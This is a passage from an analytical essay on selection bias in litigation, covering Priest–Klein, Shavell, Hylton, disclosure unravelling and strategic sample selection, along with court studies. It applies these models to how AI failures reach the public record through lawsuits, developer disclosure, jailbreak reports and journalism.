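| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink | True |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True when errors are small enough, but not always otherwise |
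| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | True as errors shrink |
| Irrelevance of the dispute distribution | The mix of strong and weak disputes does not affect the win rate at trial | True as errors shrink |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the people who decide cases | Generally false |

The proofs need few assumptions about the mix of disputes. The density of disputes along the line, g(y), must be bounded everywhere, and it must be continuous and greater than zero at y∗. Otherwise it can have any shape.

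The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is the most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a weaker version of the limit result. It can hold only if the stakes are equal and plaintiffs would not have won exactly half of all disputes if all had gone to trial. Lee and Klerman prove that, under these conditions, it holds for sufficiently small errors. They also prove it for errors of any size under Priest and Klein's assumptions, if g is symmetric and log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with the normal distribution, which rules out separate peaks and very heavy tails.

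Without those conditions the hypothesis can fail badly. Lee and Klerman construct a case in which half of the disputes lie just below the standard and the other half lie far above it. Suppose, with the same trial rates as before, that defendants would narrowly win 500 disputes, of which 30% go to trial, and plaintiffs would easily win the other 500, of which 1% go to trial. Plaintiffs would win half of all the disputes, but they win only 5 of the 155 trials, or 3%, so selection has moved the rate away from 50%. Something like this could happen if most companies barely complied with a rule and a few ignored it completely.

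In the formulas for P_p and P_d, the parties form their beliefs as if all values of y were equally common. A plaintiff's lawyer who knew that most complaints were baseless would be more cautious about one that looked strong. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, attributes the formulas to a mathematical error, in which Priest and Klein used the overall distribution of a party's errors where they needed the distribution given that party's estimate. Lee and Klerman instead say that the formulas make sense if the parties do not know the mix of disputes. That may be realistic for lawsuits over a new technology, where lawyers have few past cases to learn from, though this is an inference. Lee and Klerman prove the limit results whether or not the parties take the mix into account.

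### Why fifty percent is only a limit

The limit result is easiest to see by measuring distances in units of σ. In the example above, a dispute two σ from the standard has a 9% chance of going to trial, whatever the value of σ. As σ shrinks, two σ becomes a shorter distance on the line, so trials come from a narrower strip around y∗. If g is continuous, it is nearly flat across a narrow enough strip, so about as many disputes fall just to the right of the standard as just to the left. Since disputes on both sides are equally likely to go to trial, plaintiffs win about half of trials.

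This was hard to prove because the number of trials also goes to zero as σ does. The win rate is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the proof has to show that the fraction approaches one half. When σ is exactly zero, both sides know who would win, so every dispute settles and there is no win rate.

The table below illustrates the model with values calculated from its formulas. Disputes follow a standard normal distribution, y∗ is 1, and the threshold for a trial is again 20 points. Plaintiffs would win 16% of these disputes if all of them went to trial.

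| σ | Disputes that go to trial | Plaintiff's win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 49.5% |

At every level of error, selection raises the win rate above 16%, but the rate gets near 50% only when hardly any disputes go to trial.

Priest and Klein thought that real litigation was close to the limit. Only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they assumed that the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee explain in their review that this was a mistake, because judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is around two thirds, and in other countries the rate is often 20% or lower. The parties must therefore be much less accurate than Priest and Klein supposed, and Klerman and Lee conclude that the limit results are probably irrelevant in practice.

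The review also finds a mistake in the value of one third that Priest and Klein used for (C − S)/J. They chose it because American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly take a third of what they win. But a plaintiff with a flat one-third fee pays that share whether she settles or goes to trial, so the fee doesn't measure the extra cost of a trial. It also leaves out everything the defendant spends.

The fifty-percent limit also depends on how the parties become accurate. In Priest and Klein's model, a fact that is hard to measure causes small mistakes on both sides, and everyone's errors shrink together. Gelbach considers a different case, in which almost everyone is exactly right and a few people remain badly wrong. Suppose that in one dispute out of 100 the plaintiff thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, the defendant thinks she has a 10% chance, and her real chance is 30%. In all other disputes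 the parties agree and settle. Plaintiffs then win 30% of trials. If such disagreements become rarer, say one dispute in 10,000, plaintiffs still win 30% of trials, although the parties as a group are almost perfectly accurate. Gelbach shows that one can get any win rate from 0 to 100% this way, without changing the condition for a trial.

The way the parties bargain also affects how often each side wins at trial. Priest and Klein did not model negotiation, so Klerman and colleagues added explicit rules for it. If one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, close disputes are still the ones that go to trial, but the side making the offer wins more than half of them. When the plaintiff makes the offer, for example, she settles nearly all the cases she would probably lose, as well as those she is almost certain to win, so she goes to trial with a moderate advantage. If the two sides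 instead submit secret figures to a third party, have equal costs and bargain equally hard, plaintiffs win 50% of trials under some assumptions. Klerman and colleagues warn that a side can win most of its trials even though the evidence only slightly favours it in each one.

### Whether win rates reveal anything about the law

Many researchers accepted the no-inferences hypothesis, the most discouraging of the six. If selection always returned the win rate to the same level, researchers could learn nothing about a change in the law by counting who won before and after it.

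Klerman and Lee replied in 2014 that the win rate stays constant only in the limit, where errors go to zero and trials disappear. If there are trials to study, errors are greater than zero. Selection is then only partial, so it reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate without removing it.

In the illustration above, suppose the court moves its standard from 1 to 0.5, so that plaintiffs would win 31% of all disputes instead of 16%. If σ is 0.5, their win rate at trial rises from 30% to 40%, which a study of a few hundred trials could probably detect. If σ is 0.01, it rises only from 49.5% to 49.8%, a change too small for almost any study to detect. Klerman and Lee find that the effect is large enough to detect in samples of reasonable size for a wide range of plausible values, and that it also holds in standard models where one side is better informed, provided the law moves far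 enough. Changes in damages are harder to interpret because in theory they can move the win rate in either direction.

In a 2016 revision of the same paper, Gelbach argued that this was too optimistic. A change in the law affects which disputes go to trial as well as who wins them, and the two effects can work against each other. Suppose a court hears 100 cases. The plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning in 50 of them and a 70% chance in the other 50, so plaintiffs win 55% overall. The law then changes so that every plaintiff's chances rise by 10 percentage points. Defendants in the 50 stronger cases now settle, while 50 weaker plaintiffs, whose chances have risen from 20% to 30%, go to trial instead of settling. The court now hears 50 cases at 50% and 50 at 30%, so the win rate falls to 40% even though the change improved every plaintiff's chances.

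Klerman and Lee rule this out in their version of the Priest–Klein model by assuming that the density of disputes is log-concave. Gelbach objects that nobody can check this assumption, because the quality of a dispute is an abstraction and we can observe only which side of the standard it fell on. Gelbach also points out that Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom looks almost identical to a normal distribution but is not log-concave.

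The point about Student's t is weaker than it looks, because log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary for the result, and a nearly normal distribution will usually give nearly the same win rates. The objection that the distribution's shape can't be observed is much stronger. Lee and Klerman acknowledge that a shift in the plaintiff's favour can lower the win rate when errors are very small and the parties know the mix of disputes. Lahav and Siegelman, who studied a fall in American win rates, note that plaintiffs can also win more often after the standard moves towards defendants.

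Klerman and Lee are right that one can sometimes learn about the law from win rates, and Priest and Klein were wrong to rule it out. But an analyst cannot tell what a particular rise or fall means from the win rate alone. The trial rate helps because, as *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* explains, the model predicts both rates from the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and the difference in their stakes. Two observed rates are not enough to determine three unknowns, so the analyst also needs independent evidence, such as case files that show how far apart the two sides' estimates were.

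## Predicting the bias when one side knows more or has more at stake

In the basic Priest–Klein model, both sides estimate a dispute's strength equally accurately and have the same amount of money at stake. Neither assumption fits a lawsuit against a chatbot's maker very well. The company holds the logs and its own test results, and if it loses, it may lose customers as well as pay damages. Economists have modelled unequal knowledge and unequal stakes, and both change which disputes go to trial. The AI examples below are again invented or inferred.

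### When only one side knows how strong the claim is

Suppose half of the people suing a company have strong claims, with an 80% chance of winning at trial, and half have weak claims, with a 20% chance. Damages are 100, and a trial costs each side 10. If every claim went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50% of them.

Suppose also that the company knows which kind of claim it faces, while the plaintiff knows only that the two kinds are equally likely. She makes one demand, and the company either pays it or goes to trial. Economists call this a screening model, because the demand sorts defendants according to what they know. A company facing a strong claim expects to pay 80 in damages and 10 in costs at trial, so it will pay up to 90 to settle. A company facing a weak claim will pay up to 30.

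| Plaintiff demands | Strong claim | Weak claim | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Settles for 30 | Settles for 30 | 30 |
| 90 | Settles for 90 | Goes to trial, worth 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 |

She does best to demand 90. All the strong claims settle, all the weak ones go to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of trials.

Now suppose that only the plaintiff knows the strength of her claim, and the company makes the single offer. A plaintiff with a strong claim expects 70 from a trial after costs, and one with a weak claim expects 10. An offer of 70 would settle every claim for 70 each. An offer of 10 would settle the weak claims for 10 each and send the strong ones to trial, where each costs the company 90, for an average of 50 per claim. The company therefore offers 10, and plaintiffs win 80% of trials.

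The disputes are the same in both versions, and half of the claims deserve to succeed. Someone estimating that share from the verdicts would get a fifth or four fifths, depending on which side had the information. The trials also come from the lopsided claims, which would mostly settle in the Priest–Klein model.

The win rate can also stay the same when the company's conduct changes. If the company became more careless and 80% of claims were strong, an uninformed plaintiff would still demand 90 and plaintiffs would still win 20% of trials, but the share of claims going to trial would fall from 50% to 20%. If fewer than a quarter of claims were strong, she would demand 30 instead and there would be no trials. The win rate is this constant because the example has only two kinds of claim, but the example still shows why an analyst needs the number of settlements as well as the verdicts.

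Shavell's *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) uses a simple model of litigation to show that the win rate at trial can take any value, and that the rate plaintiffs would have achieved in the settled cases can take any other value. Gelbach sets out Shavell's model with two types of claim, as here. If the two probabilities are changed to 0.95 and 0.7, for example, an uninformed plaintiff will still make the high demand. Plaintiffs then win 70% of trials, even though the company has the information. They would have won 82.5% if every dispute had gone to trial, so selection still lowers the win rate, but it remains far above 20%.

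Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted more specifically that plaintiffs win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs do. This prediction needs further assumptions, which Hylton (2000) spells out for informed defendants in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*. He assumes that each defendant knows whether it took proper care and that courts usually judge correctly. Careless defendants sometimes bluff by offering as little as a careful one would, and plaintiffs reject some low offers to discourage this. Careless defendants still settle more often, so careful ones are over-represented at trial, where they lose only if the court makes a mistake. Plaintiffs' win rate can still exceed 50% if the sums at stake are small and most defendants were careless.

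Worse courts can therefore produce fewer wins for plaintiffs. If courts become more likely to condemn careful defendants, careless ones may respond by settling more often, which leaves a higher proportion of careful defendants at trial. Hylton's model also produces no trials when either all potential defendants take care or none do, so an absence of verdicts against an industry would be consistent with either a very good safety record or a very bad one.

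### When both sides know something

Klerman and colleagues call the assumption of one-sided knowledge extreme and unrealistic. A dismissed worker who sues for discrimination knows how her supervisor treated her, and her employer knows how her work compared with other people's. Each can find out some of what the other knows. A user and a chatbot company are probably in a similar position. Both may have a copy of the conversation, and the user knows what happened afterward.

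In Klerman and colleagues' model of such disputes, close cases go to trial and the side making the only settlement offer wins most of them. When the plaintiff makes the offer and each side's trial costs are a third of the damages, plaintiffs win 68% of trials if courts make no mistakes. When courts do make mistakes, plaintiffs win between 55% and 80% of trials in the simulations, depending on how the court errs and how aggressive the plaintiff's demands are. Plaintiffs win 50% if chance decides who makes the offer, the sides have equal costs, and courts err equally often in both directions.

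In the 2018 paper, the fifty-percent limit holds with take-it-or-leave-it offers only if neither side has the advantage of always making them. Klerman and Lee's later review overstates this result by saying that the limit remains valid with such offers, without that condition.

A 50% win rate does not prove that the cases at trial were close. Klerman and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Friedman and Wittman in which the lopsided disputes go to trial when trials are cheap. Plaintiffs still win half of these trials because the hopeless claims and the nearly certain ones balance each other.

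### When one side has more to lose

Priest and Klein recognised that a verdict can be worth more to one side than to the other. Lee and Klerman give the example of a manufacturer in a product-liability case. Besides having to pay damages, it may lose its reputation, and other plaintiffs may use the judgment against it. A patent holder can have more at stake than the firm it sues, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would end its claims under that patent against everyone else.

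To model this, let J be everything the defendant loses if the plaintiff wins, and let αJ be what the plaintiff gains. The condition for a trial becomes

αP_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

where α is less than 1 if the defendant has more at stake. Suppose an AI company would pay 100 in damages and lose another 100 in sales if a court found its chatbot at fault. J is then 200 and α is 0.5. Each side's trial costs are 10, and settling is free. The table compares three disputes.

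| | Weak | Even | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate of her chances | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Company's estimate of her chances | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Least she will accept | 30 | 60 | 85 |
| Most the company will pay, damages only | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| Most it will pay, with lost sales | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Outcome, damages only | Trial | Trial | Trial |
| Outcome, with lost sales | Trial | Settlement | Settlement |

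Concern for its reputation makes the company much more willing to pay when it thinks it may lose, but hardly changes what it will pay when it expects to win. It never goes to trial unless it puts the plaintiff's chances below 40%. If disputes are equally common at every point along the line, plaintiffs in the model win about 30% of trials, compared with 50% when stakes are equal. Lee and Klerman prove that, with this even spread, the side with more at stake wins more than half of trials however accurate the parties are. For other mixes of disputes, they prove this only as the parties' errors shrink.

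Only losses that depend on the verdict belong in J. If a trial would embarrass the company whatever the result, for example by making its internal emails public, the embarrassment should be counted with the costs of going to trial. It makes settlement more attractive in every dispute, including those the company would win. To predict the bias, an analyst therefore has to know whether the company wants to avoid any trial or only an unfavorable verdict.

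In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, Waldfogel (1993) inferred from American cases that defendants have more at stake in tort cases, which concern wrongful injury, and plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases. Most of the chatbot suits imagined here would be torts. But a low plaintiff win rate in such cases could also come from companies knowing more than plaintiffs. Klerman and Lee point out the same difficulty with medical malpractice, where doctors have reputations to protect and know more about the treatment.

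They know of no work on unequal stakes in models where one side knows more. The two-claim example at the start of this section suggests that the effects need not simply add up, because the effect of unequal stakes can depend on which side knows more. Suppose bad publicity from a loss costs the company 100 in sales, on top of the 100 in damages. If only the company knows the strength of each claim, the plaintiff raises her demand from 90 to 170. The weak claims still go to trial, and she still wins 20% of them. If only plaintiffs know, the low offer would now cost the company 90 on average, because losing to strong claims costs more. Paying everyone 70 is cheaper, so every claim settles and there are no verdicts.

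### When one side can decide alone

Both parties must agree to a settlement, but a developer that has tested its own model can withhold the results without anyone else's consent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why publishing good results and hiding bad ones fails under certain conditions.

Suppose developers have tested how often their models refuse dangerous requests, and scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 are equally common. Developers can publish their scores for free but cannot falsify them, and everyone knows that they have run the test. An evaluator who assumed that a silent developer was average would give it 50. Developers with 90 and 70 would then publish to show that they are above average. The remaining silent developers have scores of 50, 30 and 10, which average 30, so those with 50 publish too. The average among silent developers falls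 to 20, and those with 30 publish. Only the worst developers stay silent, and the evaluator correctly infers their score. Economists call this unravelling from the top.

The argument fails if a developer may be silent because it has no result to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager can hide bad news when investors are unsure whether the manager has any news. Suppose only half of the developers have run the test, and nobody outside can tell which half. A silent developer may be untested, with an expected score of 50, or may be hiding a low score. If those with 30 and 10 stay silent, the average for all silent developers is about 41. That is higher than either of their scores, so neither has a reason to publish, though a developer with 50 still does.

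An evaluator who reasons this way is right about silent developers on average but badly wrong about the worst ones, because a model that scored 10 is estimated at 41. Someone who averages only the published scores gets 70, although the average for all tested models is 50. If 90% of developers had run the test, a developer whose model scored 30 would publish, and the estimate for silent developers would fall to about 24. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of a low score when nearly everyone is known to have run the test.

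AI developers may have many innocent reasons for staying silent. A company may not have run a particular test, may have promised a customer confidentiality, or may fear that publishing a jailbreak will help people use it. These explanations also protect companies with something to hide. Unravelling also requires evaluators to notice what is missing, and a customer who reads only the published scores will not ask about the others.

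### When the evaluator expects selection

Evidence that someone picked because it looks favourable may still be useful to a reader who knows how they picked it. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines when such evidence is more useful than the same amount of randomly selected evidence.

A researcher studies a drug whose true effect is θ. Each observation equals θ plus random noise. The researcher collects k observations and reports only the highest, and the evaluator knows k. If the noise in one observation is at most x with probability F(x), the noise in the highest of k is at most x with probability F(x)^k, because the noise in all k must be at most x. The evaluator can allow for this selection by requiring a higher result before approving the drug.

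The result depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the drug's effect is either 0 or 1, and the evaluator sets the bar so that 20% of useless drugs pass. The table gives the share of useful drugs the evaluator would then reject, calculated from the standard form of each distribution.

| Noise | One random observation | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44% | 18% |
| Gumbel | 55% | 55% |
| Exponential | 46% | 54% |

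With normal noise, very lucky observations are rare, so the best of ten usually lies within a fairly narrow range above the true effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.59, compared with 1 for a random observation. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, and the best of ten varies more than a random observation does. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes, keeps exactly the same shape under this kind of selection and only shifts to the right. Once the evaluator subtracts the shift, the best of ten is exactly as informative as a random observation.

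The paper's working version, *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), gives the exact condition for a single reported observation. More selection makes the evidence more accurate if −log F is log-concave, and less accurate if −log F is log-convex (its logarithm never curves downwards). For several reported observations, the 2021 theorem uses the reverse hazard rate, the density of the data divided by F.

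A chosen result can be more useful to an evaluator than a random one, but seeing all ten would be at least as good as seeing only the best. The benefit also depends on knowing k. The working version finds that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, although selected evidence can sometimes still beat random evidence. Outsiders rarely know how many results an AI developer discarded or how the noise was distributed, so they cannot assume that a chosen result is better than a random one.

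As an exception, selection may help evaluators who don't expect it at all, if they start out strongly inclined to reject. Inflated results lead them to approve more often, and they may gain more from accepting useful drugs than they lose from accepting useless ones.

### A laboratory test

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, earlier studied a simpler model in which a researcher chooses where to run a trial. Their real-world example is 111 trials of an American energy-saving programme. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, so they overstated how well it worked. In the model, an evaluator with high standards is worse off when the researcher picks the site or which results to report, but can be better off when the researcher uses private knowledge to decide who receives the treatment.

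In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested the choice of site with paid volunteers in Montreal. A computer filled each of two bins with 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability. One player, the researcher, chose a bin, and the computer revealed its colour to both players. The other player, the evaluator, then accepted or rejected the pair of bins. Accepting earned the evaluator one point per red ball, and rejecting earned a fixed 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned 100 points if the evaluator accepted and nothing otherwise.

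For the first 30 rounds, the researcher chose a bin without knowing the colour of either. For the next 30, the researcher privately learned the colour of one bin before choosing. The best strategy is to show that bin if it is red and otherwise show the other bin. Red then appears three quarters of the time instead of half, and is weaker evidence, worth 67 points on average instead of 75. Blue becomes conclusive, because it appears only when both bins are blue.

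The experiment had 18 pairs of players, and in a further session 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the best strategy. Human researchers followed that strategy in 83.9% of their choices, and a third of them did so in every round. Evaluators adjusted much less than the theory predicts. Those who could keep 70 points should have accepted red when the choice was blind and rejected it when the choice was informed. With human researchers, they accepted red 51% of the time when the choice was blind and 46% when it was informed. With the computer, the rates were 65% and 46%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was not knowing what the other person would do.

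Degan and colleagues then calculated each player's expected points from these choices. The figures for evaluators combine the human and computer sessions.

| Points for rejecting | Evaluator, blind choice | Evaluator, informed choice | Researcher, blind choice | Researcher, informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| 40 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| 70 | 69.9 | 68.4 | 29.2 | 33.7 |

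As the theory predicts, selection helped evaluators who were roughly neutral or inclined to accept, and hurt those who needed strong evidence. The theory also predicts that researchers lose at 10 and at 70, because a rational evaluator becomes too suspicious, but in the laboratory they gained at 70 and neither gained nor lost at 10. The paper's claim that researchers always benefit therefore overstates the result at 10.

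The experiment is small, and the informed rounds always came second, so practice may explain some of the evaluators' gains. Its two-colour evidence also doesn't meet the conditions of the 2021 theorem, so it tests the earlier model and provides little evidence about normal or exponential noise. Most relevant to AI, people who knew the researcher could choose with inside information still gave too much credit to good results. A safety evaluator who approves only on strong evidence resembles the players with 70 points, the group that selection hurt. That comparison is an inference, and real evaluators have more experience than laboratory volunteers.

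### Who can keep an AI failure out of the record

The table applies these ideas to four ways an AI failure can stay out of the record. The predictions are inferences, because the models cover lawsuits, disclosures and trials of treatments, not jailbreaks or news stories.

| Who decides | Gain from keeping a case out | Gain from making it public | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and company, by settling | The user gets money without risk, and the company avoids a verdict | Each hopes for a better result in court | Verdicts understate fault if the company knows more or fears losing more, and overstate it if users know more |
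| Developer alone | Protects sales and avoids regulation | Shows that its model is safer than silence would suggest | Published results look too good, especially where outsiders cannot tell which tests it ran |
| Outside finder, such as a jailbreaker | Saves the work of writing up failed attempts, or earns a reward for private reporting | Wins attention, clients or a reputation | Successful attacks appear without the attempts that failed, so models look easier to break |
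| Journalist | Saves space and time for better stories | Attracts readers | New and alarming failures crowd out slow or familiar ones |

These biases can work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A developer's flattering test results and a jailbreaker's best attacks may concern different failures, so averaging the two would give a moderate-looking number with no clear meaning.

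The comparison with litigation fails in several ways. A developer that withholds a test is not bargaining with anyone, so there is no reason to expect the published results to be close calls or to attach special significance to a jailbreak that works half the time.

A failure that several people know about can also become public if any one of them reveals it. A developer's silence is therefore most effective for failures that only the developer can detect, such as those in internal tests or unreleased models. Failures that any user can reproduce are harder to hide, and the record of them will depend more on finders and journalists.

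In the Priest–Klein model, courts apply a decision standard that both sides know, but a jailbreaker may count any forbidden sentence as a success while the developer counts only answers that would help someone do harm. The two can then publish different numbers for the same model even if neither hides a case.

Jailbreaks also differ from lawsuits because a plaintiff's injury exists before anyone decides whether to sue, whereas a jailbreaker produces a failure by looking for one. The number of published jailbreaks therefore depends partly on how many people are looking and what they hope to gain. A model that few people attack may have no published jailbreaks even if it is easy to break.

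## Testing for selection: methods and findings from court studies

Court records strongly support Priest and Klein's claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, but only weakly support their prediction of a 50% win rate. Both claims are hard to test because a settled case normally leaves no verdict to compare with those in tried cases. Researchers have therefore examined settled cases directly, compared courts that try different shares of their cases, studied events that changed the quality of claims, and tried to explain why win rates differ from 50%.

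### Looking inside settled cases

American malpractice insurers keep a file on every claim, whether or not it reaches court. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors read 1,452 closed files from five insurers and judge whether a medical error had harmed the patient. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% (91 of 889) went to a verdict, compared with 23% (117 of 515) of those that involved an injury but no error. Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test of whether selection occurs.

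Much older cases, from thirteenth-century England, allow a similar comparison. Victims there prosecuted most crimes themselves and often settled with the accused. From 1239, royal judges put many defendants on trial even though they had settled. The judges could do this without the victim's help because jurors were local men expected to know the facts already. In 1247, for example, John son of Benedict had settled with Ivo Quarel and told the court that he did not want to prosecute. The jurors reported that Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet and had him locked up on a false charge of theft. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

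Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, compared the verdicts in settled and tried cases. Juries found 82% guilty as charged among defendants who had settled, but only 37% among those who had not. Klerman and Lee's later review mistakenly swaps these two figures.

The table puts the two studies side by side, with the malpractice percentages recalculated from the published counts.

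| | Settled | Tried | Dropped, or closed without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claims that involved an error | 82% of 748 | 44% of 208 | 41% of 448 |
| Medieval defendants guilty as charged | 82% of 60 | 37% of 123 | 21% of 57 |

In both studies, the settled cases were much stronger than the tried ones. Someone who judged American doctors or medieval defendants from trials alone would have thought too well of them. The models predict this when defendants have more to lose or know more than the other side. Both explanations are as plausible for the medieval defendants as for doctors, since a convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king and the victim got none of it. Klerman found that the medieval data fit both explanations and did not show which was correct.

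Each study has a weakness that could exaggerate the difference. The doctors who read the malpractice files could see how each claim had ended, because removing that information was impractical. They may have been more likely to find an error when the insurer had paid. More than three quarters of the trials ended with no payment, so this bias would make tried claims look weaker than they were.

The published counts suggest that the problem could be serious. Among claims that ended without payment, 22% of those with an error had gone to trial, compared with 29% of those without one. Among paid claims, the figures were 6% and 8%. Most of the gap between 10% and 23% disappears when we compare claims with the same outcome. Hindsight could have created the gap, but the same pattern could also appear if the doctors judged accurately and payments mostly followed merit. The doctors' judgments were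 also only moderately consistent. When a second doctor reread a tenth of the files, agreement about error scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses.

The main problem with the medieval study is that 53% of the settled cases have no recorded verdict. If all of those defendants were innocent, only 38% of defendants who settled were guilty as charged, almost the same share as in tried cases. Klerman thinks this is unlikely because clerks reliably recorded innocent verdicts when the victim had dropped the case. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this would have been sensible only if guilty defendants did settle more often.

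A third group of settled cases, from New York, shows hardly any selection. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the winnings must file a confidential statement when a case ends, even if the client gets nothing. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses the statements for 292,689 cases from 2004 to 2013. The average settlement was $89,168, close to the average court award of $92,534, which counts losses as zero.

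Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, suggested that selection in these cases may be small or absent. In their model, the two sides agree on the chance of winning but disagree about the size of the damages. If the two sides' errors in estimating damages are proportional to the damages, large and small cases are equally likely to go to trial.

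The match between the averages is imprecise because a few very large payments strongly affect both. The published standard deviations imply that the true averages could differ by about $20,000 in either direction. The comparison also leaves out 38,532 cases that clients abandoned. Counting those as zero would reduce the average for untried cases to about $77,000. Helland and colleagues excluded them because the standard models do not predict large numbers of settlements with no payment. That is reasonable for testing those models, but finding out whether trials represent all claims would require including the abandoned cases.

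More importantly, the New York data record how much money claims brought in, not how strong they were. Settled claims could be stronger than tried ones and still bring in the same average amount if defendants were better at bargaining. Helland and colleagues also showed that more flexible versions of the standard models, all of which involve selection, can reproduce the New York figures. Klerman and Lee describe a study of American tax cases by Leandra Lederman, which found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial. The New York result is a reason to doubt that selection is equally strong everywhere, but it is weak evidence that selection was absent in New York.

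To run this kind of test on AI failures, researchers would need a random sample of complaints, including those that companies settled or kept private. Reviewers should not know which complaints became public or how they ended. Insurers' files might eventually provide such a sample.

### Comparing trial rates with win rates

Researchers who can't see settled cases can often still find out what share of cases goes to trial and how often plaintiffs win. The main models relate these two rates differently. In the Priest–Klein model, as the parties predict outcomes more accurately, fewer cases go to trial and the plaintiff win rate approaches 50%. If only one side is well informed, it goes to trial only when it expects to win, so its win rate should approach 100% as trials become rare.

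Waldfogel made this comparison across American judges and types of case. According to Klerman and Lee, plaintiffs won close to 50% of trials where only about 10% of cases were tried, while win rates varied widely where trials were common. Waldfogel's later paper, *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, found that the overall pattern fitted the Priest–Klein explanation better than an explanation based on one-sided information, but it also found signs that one side knew more early in a lawsuit. American courts make the parties exchange evidence before trial, which may well have removed that early advantage.

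In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel then gathered independent evidence about each of the model's inputs and compared it with the values the model needed to explain the trial and win rates. The model fitted four of six types of case. It could explain the other two only after Siegelman and Waldfogel allowed plaintiffs to be more uncertain than defendants. That change is believable, but an extra adjustable number usually improves a model's fit whether or not the model is right, so four out of six is the fairer score.

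Nearly all the early tests used American data. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, tested the model on about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer people have lawyers and the parties have no broad right to each other's evidence. They found "strongly suggestive" support for the model, including its 50% prediction, and rejected the prediction that one-sided information would push win rates away from 50% as trials became rare. The support is impressive because Priest and Klein had American courts in mind when they designed the model.

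The basic model also has trouble explaining why fewer than 25% of the Taiwanese cases settle. If the stakes are equal and a trial costs more than a settlement, the model implies that at most half of disputes go to trial, because the plaintiff is the more optimistic side only half the time. Some unsettled cases probably ended without a real contest. But if most were genuine trials, something else must be preventing settlement, such as a general tendency for parties to overestimate their own chances. Chang and Hubbard tentatively favour explanations of that kind.

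Gelbach (2016) showed that a sufficiently general version of the Priest–Klein model can produce nearly any combination of trial rates and win rates, and can even reproduce Shavell's model of one-sided information. Comparing the two rates can therefore reject only simple versions of the models. A good fit shows that the Priest–Klein explanation is possible, but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

When trials are rare, the plaintiff win rate gets close to 50% only if they are rare because the parties predict well. In the earlier illustration of the basic model, plaintiffs would win 16% of all disputes, but they win 30% of trials when σ, the size of the parties' errors, is 0.5. If trials became so expensive that hardly any took place, while the errors stayed the same, the win rate would be about 37% under the model's formulas. *Narrower Door to Approach the 50%*, a study of Chinese commercial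 lawsuits, goes further and concludes that when costs decide which cases go ahead, cases with more certain outcomes are more likely to do so, and the win rate can end up far from 50%.

For lawsuits over AI, this test would require the number of complaints, settlements, trials and verdicts for many products or courts. Counts of published jailbreaks could not replace these figures, because nobody knows how many attempts went unpublished, so no equivalent of a trial rate can be calculated.

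### Changes in the quality of claims

Recessions provide a different kind of test. A worker dismissed in a recession has more reason to sue, even with a weak case, because finding another job is harder. If selection always returned the win rate to the same level, these extra weak claims would settle and the win rate would not change.

Siegelman and Donohue (1995), in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation*, found that claims filed during recessions were more likely to settle, but that plaintiffs also won a smaller share of those that did not settle. Selection had removed only some of the weak claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, adding 300 hopeless claims would likewise lower the win rate from 46% to 44% if 1% of clear disputes went to trial, and from 29% to 24% if 10% did.

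Klerman and Lee know of only one study that directly tests whether win rates respond to the quality of claims, and they regard it as good evidence that win rates do. They also point out that verdicts vary with judges' characteristics, such as race, gender and the president who appointed them. This variation would be hard to explain if selection cancelled every influence on the win rate.

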